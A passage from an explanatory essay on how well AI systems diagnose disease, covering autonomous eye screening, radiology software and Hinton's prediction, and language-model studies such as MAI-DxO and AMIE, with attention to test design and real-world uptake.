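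IDx-DR is not generally intelligent, yet it makes a diagnosis that used to take a trained person, so not every diagnosis needs general intelligence. This doesn't refute the necessity claim, which is about the full range of diagnosis. Most of the open-ended work is over before IDx-DR begins, which leaves it a closed question, in Pople's terms. Somebody has already found that the patient has diabetes and has no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded people who reported blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss.

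The system is also not designed to detect other eye diseases in the photographs. In the trial, the Wisconsin readers noticed that 11 patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma. IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. Another 26 had deposits or thinning that can point to macular degeneration, and 13 of them got a negative result. These numbers are small, and the trial was not meant to measure this. But the patients with negative results would have been told to return in a year, whereas an eye doctor might have looked further. The FDA attached a warning that the system is only for detecting diabetic retinopathy.

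IDx-DR selects patients for referral partly with a crude check of image quality. The check flags blurred photographs, but it can't flag a sharp photograph of a different disease.

Screening for retinopathy was also unusually well suited to automation. CRSToday's *AI Beyond the Clinic* points out that it already relied on standard photographs and agreed grading thresholds. Later AI products for eye disease mostly help a doctor manage a patient over time. They have to work at every stage of a disease and with different machines, and the doctor still makes the decision.

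### Eight years of slow uptake

Photographing eyes has proved harder in ordinary use than it was in the trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. They used no eye drops and didn't allow staff to retake photographs that the system had rejected. Staff couldn't get a usable set of photographs from 10.5% of the patients, and the system rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. The patients without a diagnosis were older on average and had smaller pupils. The system's diagnoses matched the eye doctor's grade on a four-point scale only 54% of the time, but nearly all the errors overstated the disease. The photographer's skill also mattered, as the system rejected 47% of one medical student's sets of photographs on the first day and none on the fourth.

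The newest American figures are similar. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, installed AI cameras in 20 clinics over three years. The clinics have used them for just over 4,000 examinations, of which 72% gave a result, according to Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*. Of those results, 18% were positive. Each clinic had at least 500 patients with diabetes but has averaged about 200 examinations in total.

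Very few Americans with diabetes have had autonomous eye screening. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes a search of the records of nearly five million of them. From 2021 to 2023, clinics billed for autonomous screening of any brand 3,440 times, covering about 0.09% of the patients. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023, while remote screening with human readers nearly tripled. The records come from 62 healthcare organisations that may not be typical, and they omit any screening that clinics didn't bill for. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. Both the clinic count and the low billing rate could be right if most of those clinics seldom use it.

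Payment is a more likely explanation for this than poor accuracy. Glance's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) reports a review of 17 studies of EyeArt, a rival system, which found 95% sensitivity and 81% specificity across more than 160,000 examinations. The national payment rate for an autonomous reading in 2023 was $40.28 by Glance's figures, or $45.75 according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. Both are more than the $29.14 for a physician's reading, but the clinic also has to buy a camera and connect it to its records, and it would have the same costs with a more intelligent system.

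The test does help when clinics use it, mainly because patients can have it during a visit they are already making. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. England's well-organised national programme, which used human graders, was screening 2.2 million people a year by 2018, far more than AI screening has reached with little organisation behind it. The deployment lag, the time between a machine being able to do a clinical task and routinely doing it without a doctor, is already more than eight years for this task, even with the regulator's permission.

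### Hinton's prediction

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

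Taken literally, this is a prediction about performance followed by advice about jobs. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading images is nearly all that radiologists do and hospitals would let a better reader take over. Most people remember it as a prediction about jobs. Knowable Magazine, for example, paraphrases it as saying that computers would replace radiologists within five years. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

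Hinton's prediction was badly wrong about jobs. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is growing steadily and will probably rise by at least 26% over the next three decades. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez). *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes fast growth in the number of scans and a continuing shortage of people to read them. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners but don't interpret the results, so their shortage is evidence of demand for scans, not of how well machines read them.

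AI products multiplied over the same period. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with correctly predicting that radiologists would work alongside machines that match or exceed their performance. A radiologist who commented on an article about the profession in the magazine Works in Progress wrote that, in their experience, the tools could find lung nodules or broken ribs but were nowhere near making more complex diagnoses. The two views are compatible, because a machine can beat a radiologist at finding nodules without being able to read a whole scan.

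### The parts of a radiologist's job

Before the breathless man's lung scan, a radiologist may have had to agree that it was the right scan, given his symptoms and any reason to avoid the injected dye. Besides ruling out a clot and noticing the infection, a careful radiologist would have checked the heart, the bones and the top of the liver, and compared the scan with any older ones. The radiologist then wrote a report and perhaps phoned the man's doctor about whether to scan the swollen calf. Some radiologists also teach, and some do procedures, such as guiding a needle into a tumour.

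The Works in Progress article included a breakdown of how radiologists spend their time, with 36.4% going to interpreting images and 17.8% to talking to colleagues. One reader objected that much of the remainder was teaching and procedures, which many radiologists don't do, and that the total included meals. Reading could well take up most of the working day for a radiologist who mainly reads scans. The breakdown therefore shows that reading is not the whole job, but it doesn't show that automating reading would make little difference.

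### Explanations that bear on intelligence

An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez thought that most jobs would be fairly safe as long as AI doesn't become "sort of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This is close to the necessity claim, but about jobs instead of diagnosis. Radiology appears to support it, since a decade of specialised products has not removed the need for radiologists, but how strongly depends on why they are still needed.

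One reason is that most of the products look for only one finding or a few. A clot detector would have correctly found no clot on the breathless man's scan, but somebody would still have had to find the pneumonia. This limits the products, but it supports the necessity claim only if nobody can build a system that checks scans for many kinds of findings without general intelligence, and single-purpose detectors can't show whether that's true.

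Software that reports normal chest X-rays is a better test, because an X-ray is normal only if it shows none of the many things that could be wrong. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues final reports on X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran the program on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 X-rays that specialists had judged abnormal, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones.

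So the program could have handled about 8% of the X-rays without a radiologist. That share is small, but the result helps show whether recognising a hard case takes the same judgement as solving it. ChestLink recognised nearly all the abnormal X-rays without having to work out what was wrong with the patients. Because it was set cautiously, it also passed 72% of the normal ones on to radiologists. A looser threshold would clear more X-rays but miss more disease. On this evidence, a narrow machine can safely handle some of the easy cases, though far from all of them.

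General-purpose models are the obvious candidates for reading many kinds of medical images, since a user can show them any image and ask an open question. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues gave several of them 50 difficult cases to diagnose from images. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. Within about two months, the same group reported 51% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The test was small, and both models are now well behind the best, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

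The scores are more useful for comparing abilities. GPT-5 could already write programs and pass medical examinations, yet it was worse than a trainee at reading these images, so general language ability evidently didn't give it a radiologist's skill. But the score rose sharply from one general model to the next, and Gemini 3 Pro wasn't built specifically for radiology. That is weak evidence that breadth in diagnosis improves with general ability. It isn't evidence that breadth requires general ability, because a company might achieve the same breadth by training a model only on scans and reports.

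Another reason for keeping radiologists is that software often does worse at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on X-rays from two American institutions and tested it on X-rays from a third. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the network scored the patient with pneumonia higher 93% of the time at the familiar institutions and 82% of the time at the new one. They also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at one of them, so the source of an X-ray was a clue to the diagnosis that became misleading elsewhere.

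Eye screening has the same problem. Retinal Physician describes a test of seven algorithms on more than 300,000 images from US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Tests used for clearance may also be too easy. A developer of mammography software, commenting on the Works in Progress article, said that companies typically validate a product on about 300 cases labelled by three radiologists, and drop the cases on which the radiologists disagree. That is one person's account, but dropping these hard cases would explain some of the disappointment.

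This gives the necessity claim some support. A radiologist who moves to another hospital soon gets used to its scanners and patients, and coping with unfamiliar conditions is part of what people mean by general intelligence. But more varied training data might also fix much of the problem in a narrow system. According to the same Retinal Physician article, the better products in a test of eight systems in England found over 98% of the patients who needed referral, and their results varied little with age, sex or ethnicity.

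### Explanations that don't

A hospital may want a radiologist even when the machine is better. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a program that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. The radiologist will still find some of the 5% that the program misses. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would overlook only 0.5% of the nodules:

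0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The radiologist also has to reject the program's false alarms without rejecting its correct findings. Some radiologists trust the program too much, and others dismiss it after one silly mistake. Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that programs that detect abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check which detections are real. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's errors. These are good reasons to keep a second reader that makes different mistakes from the first. But the second reader wouldn't have to be a person or generally intelligent, and another program with different weaknesses might do.

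Liability keeps radiologists in place regardless of how accurately they or the software read scans. When a radiologist signs a report, a patient harmed by a mistake knows whom to sue. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The mammography developer described a half-hour conversation with a manager at a large American hospital organisation about keeping the software's decisions out of the medical record so that lawyers couldn't use them. The developer also said that clinics resisted a product that found missed cancers, because admitting the misses looked bad.

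Payment can encourage the use of software that doesn't help or discourage the use of software that does. Several commenters on the Works in Progress article recalled that American insurers paid extra for years for an early kind of mammography software, although it didn't help. Autonomous eye screening does help, but hardly anyone uses it. How widely hospitals use a product is therefore poor evidence of its ability. The rules on who may practise without a doctor are a further obstacle unrelated to ability.

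The last explanation is that people use more of a service when it gets cheaper or faster. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, a radiologist who had spent 36.4% of the time on it would need only 63.6% as long for each scan. The same number of radiologists could then handle 57% more scans:

1 / 0.636 ≈ 1.57

If doctors ordered 57% more scans, no radiologist would lose work. The switch from film to digital imaging may have raised demand in this way, though one radiologist who otherwise praised the Works in Progress article replied that CT and MRI use was already climbing long before. It is even less clear that AI has caused the present demand, because software hasn't yet taken over most of the reading or made scans much cheaper.

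Growth in demand also protects radiologists' jobs only while each extra scan creates some work for them. Radiologists never see the X-rays that ChestLink clears, so doubling the number of those X-rays would not add to their work. If autonomous programs could clear most scans and take on the rest of the reporting, the number of radiologists could fall even as the number of scans kept rising.

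## Language models on difficult written cases

Each of the eye and X-ray programs analyzes one kind of picture to answer a preset question. A language model, which learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, is much less restricted. A doctor can describe any patient to it and ask what is wrong, without first listing possible diseases. Since 2024, language models have outscored doctors on some of the hardest published cases, sometimes by a wide margin. The strength of this evidence depends on how the model received the facts of each case and what help the doctors had.

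### Why one journal's cases became the standard test

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series researchers still use. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) write in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* that since the 1950s the cases have been a standard test for programs that produce differential diagnoses.

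The journal picks difficult, instructive cases from many parts of medicine, with diagnoses ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to a tumour that was lowering a newborn's blood sugar. Each write-up is several pages long and ends with a diagnosis that testers can use as the reference standard. New cases keep appearing, so testers can choose ones published after a model finished training.

The main alternative, multiple-choice questions like those in medical exams, has become too easy. In Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, says that AI now gets near-perfect marks on them. He adds that no patient ever came to see him with "a nice summary."

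But the journal's cases are also tidy summaries, each written by a doctor who knew the answer and chose which facts to include. The answers are also published. The journal charges for access, but AI developers may have trained their models on some of the cases, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

### o1-preview on printed cases

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, on 143 of the journal's cases. They gave it all the information in each case at once and asked for a differential diagnosis. Two physicians then compared its lists with the published answers.

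The right diagnosis was on o1-preview's list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. On 70 of the cases, the researchers could compare o1-preview with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of these, and GPT-4 did in 72.9%. A language model isn't limited to a fixed set of diseases, so its testers don't have to drop cases that fall outside one, as INTERNIST-1's testers did.

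Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's scores on older and newer cases to check whether it was remembering answers. It listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before its training ended and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Memory therefore can't explain most of the result. But the percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases were new to the model, and with so few, even a 15-point drop might not have been statistically significant.

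Brodeur and colleagues also asked the model which test it would order next. The two physicians agreed on the marks for 86% of its answers, slightly more often than they had agreed about the diagnoses. But their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.28, compared with 0.66 for the diagnoses. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when markers give nearly every answer the same mark, because they would then agree most of the time by chance. The marks for choosing tests are therefore weaker evidence than the marks for diagnosis.

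### o1 on emergency patients

*Science* published the finished study in April 2026, which included real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. ChatAI's *AI Diagnoses Patients More Accurately Than Doctors in Emergency Room Study* (2026) reports that a preview version of o1 and two physicians worked from the records of 76 patients. Ticong's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* (2026) reports that the physicians were attendings, meaning fully trained hospital doctors, and that the comparison was blind. The researchers graded the diagnoses at three points between triage, when staff decide who needs care most urgently, and admission to the hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) adds that the model also did well at deciding how to manage patients'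 care.

The model's lead was clear in the early stages, when the records contained the least information. It gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for about 67% of patients, while the physicians did so for roughly 50% to 55%, according to a *Science* news story quoted by Human Progress. If those figures cover all 76 patients, the model met that standard for about 51 of them and the better physician for about 42. That nine-patient lead is encouraging, but some of it could be due to chance.

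These records were much less tidy than the journal's cases. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, considered the main finding to be that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", as he told NPR, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Still, hospital staff had already met the patients, questioned them and decided what to write down. The two physicians compared with the model had only the same written records, so they couldn't watch a patient walk in or ask another question, which would normally give a doctor an advantage over a program that only reads. The study is good evidence that the model could interpret an emergency record at least as well as an experienced doctor, but it didn't test whether the model could have produced the record.

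### How MAI-DxO works

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tried to test the part of diagnosis that comes before the summary. They turned 304 of the journal's cases, from 2017 to 2025, into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then can ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the exercise. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, has not improved on antibiotics.

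A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case, including the answer. It gives out a finding, such as the result of a chest scan, only when the player asks for it. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results or offer hints.

Players often ordered tests that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this signaled to players that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without telling the player that it was invented. The invented results could also have given away the answer, because the gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis when it made them up. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

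Another language model marks the final answer from 1 to 5. An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 4, meaning it identifies the main disease and any missing detail would hardly change the patient's management. Microsoft's physicians also marked 112 of the answers and disagreed with the model's marking on only five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

The researchers also estimated the cost of reaching each diagnosis. A visit cost $300 and covered any number of questions until the player ordered a test. A program matched each test to American hospital billing codes and looked up the price in one large health system's list. If tests had been free, a player could have ordered every available scan and biopsy without penalty. Cost is only a rough measure of how tests affect patients, and the score did not separately count pain, risk or delay.

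MAI-DxO, short for MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is Microsoft's own player. It is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors on a panel:

| Panel member | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between the diseases on the list |
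| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that are just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent |

The panel debates, then asks questions, orders tests or, once confident enough, gives a diagnosis. It debates again after each set of answers. In one version, the panel also receives the estimated cost of its tests and can cancel some.

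One patient, admitted to hospital with alcohol withdrawal, had then become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient. It ordered a brain scan and an EEG, spent $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. With the panel, o3 considered from the start what poisons a patient might find in a hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, the gatekeeper's simulated patient admitted drinking some, and a blood test confirmed it. The total cost was $795.

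In this game, a model starts with an open question and has to decide what to find out, which is much of what Blois thought computers were poorly suited to. But the simulated patient admitted drinking the sanitiser as soon as the panel asked, whereas a real patient might have denied it.

### Why the doctors' scores rose

In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO used o3 and scored between 79.9% and 85.5%, depending on its budget. The 21 doctors who played the same game averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. Microsoft's headline claim was that its system was four times as accurate as doctors.

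*Science* published a new version in October 2026, in which MAI-DxO scored 83% and doctors scored 36%. Microsoft's system was now a little more than twice as accurate as the doctors, and almost all of the change came from the doctors' higher score. In the earlier test, Nori and colleagues had told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The doctors who scored 36% had textbooks and online references, and those without them scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Under the old rule, Microsoft's system would still have been almost four times as accurate as the doctors.

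The table compares the two versions and gives the estimated cost per case where there is one. Most of the 2026 figures come from 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the *Science* paper.

| | 2025 version (o3) | 2026 version (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 19.9%, $2,963 | about 22% |
| Doctors with references | – | about 36%, $4,725 |
| Model alone | 78.6%, $7,850 | 78.9%, $8,409 |
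| Model with MAI-DxO | 81.9%, $4,735 | 83.2%, $5,430 |
| Model with MAI-DxO and a budget | 79.9%, about $2,400 | 80.9%, $2,241 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5%, $7,184 | – |

The 36% is the fairer comparison because doctors do look things up, though it could slightly overstate their ability. Nori and colleagues had originally banned search engines because the cases are online, and a doctor who searched for an unusual set of symptoms might have found the published answer.

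The test was still hard on the doctors in other ways. Of the 21 in the 2025 version, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Doctors like these would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, and often wouldn't order the final tests themselves. In the test, they also had to work alone, through a text chat. There was no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they averaged about 12 minutes per case. A doctor would normally spend far longer on an unexplained illness that ended up in a medical journal.

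Nori and colleagues acknowledged that nobody should expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases, and asked whether such a system should be compared with a whole hospital team instead. Neither version of the study included a team. Miller and colleagues' old results give a rough idea of what difference one might make. The journal's invited discussants, who had the whole case and time to prepare, found 35 of the 43 major diagnoses, or 81%. Their cases and the marking were different, and they didn't have to decide which tests to order. Still, this suggests that the best language models are about as good at these cases as the experts the journal invites, not several times better.

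### How much comes from the underlying model

The panel of simulated doctors attracted much of the attention, but it adds fairly little accuracy to a strong model. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% and the panel raised this by 4.3 points. Compared with doctors who had references, then, the model by itself accounts for about nine-tenths of the lead:

(78.9 − 36) / (83.2 − 36) = 42.9 / 47.2 ≈ 0.91

A better model makes a bigger difference than the panel does. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored 49.3% without the panel, nearly 30 points below o3 but still above the most accurate of the 21 doctors. The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. It helped weak models most, probably because it made them keep a list of diseases and look for evidence against their first idea. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news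 report, the *Science* paper's data also show that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best.

With a strong model, the panel's main benefit is lower cost. It cut the estimated cost of GPT-5's diagnoses by about a third, though they still cost more than those of doctors with references. Giving the panel a budget as well brought the cost to less than half that of the doctors, with little loss of accuracy. So GPT-5 could already solve most of the cases, but it ordered many unnecessary tests.

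These models were not built specifically for medicine, and their skill at diagnosis improved along with their general abilities, as Gemini 3 Pro's did on radiologists' images. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored almost the same without the panel, but that doesn't necessarily mean progress has stopped. The best systems already score over 80% on this test, so a better one has little room to score higher, and some of the remaining cases may have disputed answers or depend on a detail that the gatekeeper never revealed.

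Memorization is unlikely to explain much of MAI-DxO's result either. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing the system, and the journal had published most of these after the models' training ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases. This check gets weaker as models are trained on more recent data, because the collection ends in 2025 and fewer of its cases will be new to them.

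### Common illnesses and healthy people

All 304 patients in the journal's cases were ill, and most had something unusual, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. This matters in a clinic because false alarms can far outnumber correct diagnoses of a rare disease, as in the earlier example of a positive test. When every patient is seriously ill, a tendency to diagnose rare diseases might even improve the score.

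The *Science* paper partly answers this with 325 cases from a large database of emergency visits, which are closer to what hospitals see every day. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% of them correctly and doctors about 47%, so the system's advantage isn't limited to rare diseases. The advantage was smaller than on the journal's cases, though, at 1.7 times the doctors' accuracy. Accuracy also counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally.

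The lead is also much larger than the 12 to 17 points Brodeur and colleagues found with emergency patients. Microsoft used newer models, and the two studies had different patients and doctors. The form of the test may matter too. The doctors in Boston read a record, as they do every day, but those in Microsoft's study had to type requests to a chat program to get the facts. Some of the difference may come from the AI being better at choosing questions, and some from doctors being unused to working this way.

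### What the written record leaves out

The breathless man described earlier didn't mention his knee operation at first because he thought it had nothing to do with his breathing. A printed case would include the operation. Microsoft's game improves on this by making the player ask about recent surgery, but the gatekeeper would then answer clearly and accurately in medical language. It would also correctly describe the swollen calf to any player who asked about the legs. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and describe symptoms ambiguously, and somebody has to examine them.

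An AI agent can do more of the diagnostic work if it has to search for the facts itself. One such agent is MIRA, which its developers tested in 2026 on 574 emergency cases in a simulated record system. But a record system contains only what somebody thought to ask, measure or write down. To test whether a model can find out what the record leaves out, researchers have to let it question real patients, as Google has begun to do with its system AMIE.

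Scoring methods can also miss diseases that should have been on a model's list. Rao and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, found that language models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weak at producing the differential. This finding may be compatible with the good lists that o1-preview produced, because Brodeur and colleagues' main score depended on whether the right answer was on the list. A list could earn full credit even if it left out several other diseases that a careful doctor would have considered. Berner and colleagues used a stricter standard in 1994, when they checked the older programs' lists against every diagnosis that a group of experts thought reasonable, and those programs did badly.

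A doctor needs the whole list of possible diagnoses to decide what to do before knowing the answer. The breathless man turned out to have pneumonia, so a program that answered "pneumonia" straight away would get full marks for its final diagnosis, even if it never listed a clot in the lung. A doctor who didn't consider a clot would have sent him home without a scan, and another patient with the same symptoms might have had a clot.

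## Language models with real patients and ordinary users

A written case leaves out the open-ended start of a consultation, which Blois thought people handled better than computers. Doctors also make most of their diagnoses at this stage. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, doctors had reached the diagnosis that was finally accepted after only reading the referral letter and taking a history.

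Few researchers have tested medical AI with real patients or ordinary users. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical AI agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. When a model talks to real people, it can go wrong because it reasons badly about the facts it has, because the conversation never brings out the important ones, or because an important fact is something nobody can type, such as a smell or how ill the patient looks. These failures have different remedies, and some are better evidence than others that diagnosis needs general intelligence.

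### AMIE at a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system that interviews patients by text. Its early trials used actors as patients. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios, each covering several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning to be at least as good as the doctors', and its plans more precise. But the doctors in the actor trials had to type to their patients, which they rarely do at work, so the comparison probably favored AMIE.

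*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 people with urgent-care appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic in Boston chatted with it up to five days before seeing a doctor. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. After 50 conversations the replies had become slow, so the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

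During a conversation, AMIE keeps a summary of the patient, lists of possible diagnoses and missing information, and a draft plan. It uses the list of missing information to choose its next question. Once it has a provisional explanation, it asks questions that could confirm or rule out that explanation. It then repeats its understanding to the patient, who can correct it. Finally, it presents some possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor.

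A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger, became very distressed or asked to stop, or if AMIE might cause harm. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in three times, once to check for a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one.

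Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to see the doctor. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's medical record, including any later test results and specialists' notes, and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among AMIE's first three suggestions for 73 patients and its first suggestion for 55 (56%).

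This reference standard is weak for 52 of the patients, because no test confirmed their diagnosis and the final answer was a clinician's working opinion. The clinic's doctors had received AMIE's list before the visit, and it may have influenced their diagnoses. But AMIE did nearly as well on the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, so this influence can't explain most of its success.

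Other physicians then rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective, which isn't surprising because the doctors could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's interview, whereas AMIE had only the chat. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, add that AMIE couldn't see the patients. Without this information, it had less basis for ruling out diseases and tended to produce longer lists of possible diagnoses. With 98 patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference in diagnostic quality.

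The study left out some of the hardest patients. Clinic staff had already judged that nobody in it needed emergency care, each patient had a single complaint, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health. During the chat, two patients turned out to want to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. One case involved pregnancy and the other mental health, so the researchers dropped both, although these were perhaps the two most open-ended consultations in the study.

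Brodeur and colleagues also examined how AMIE's list changed during each conversation. When AMIE ended up right, its list was usually good from the first exchange and improved with more questions. When it ended up wrong, more questions didn't help. Its confidence rose in both cases, so the rise couldn't be used to tell which patients AMIE had misjudged. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier research showing that doctors' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right.

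The Boston study had no control group, so it couldn't show whether talking to AMIE improves care. A larger randomized study might, because it compares the AI with standard practice in patients recruited across the United States. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the study, a collaboration with the American healthcare provider Included Health, in February 2026. Google has since launched it but doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

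### When users lead the conversation

AMIE asked its patients relevant questions, but people who use an ordinary chatbot mostly have to decide for themselves what to mention. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of how well this works, led by the University of Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. The participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

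The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports the results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The models could nearly always name a relevant condition when they had the whole scenario, so most of the drop in accuracy at naming conditions must have happened in the conversation. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out details or got them wrong. The models sometimes gave misleading information, and people had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, adds that the models sometimes fixed on a single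 word or gave inconsistent answers about similar symptoms.

On the second measure, by contrast, most of the shortfall was present even without users. The models alone fell about 44 percentage points short of a perfect score, and people using them fell about 56 points short. The models were evidently much better at identifying what a patient might have than at judging how urgently the patient needed help.

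The participants were not ill, so the trial's results are hard to apply to patients. Somebody with a real headache can answer questions that a script doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, looked at people with symptoms of their own. It recruited 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app and randomly assigned each to one of five chatbots, all based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. Two asked the standard questions that doctors learn, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

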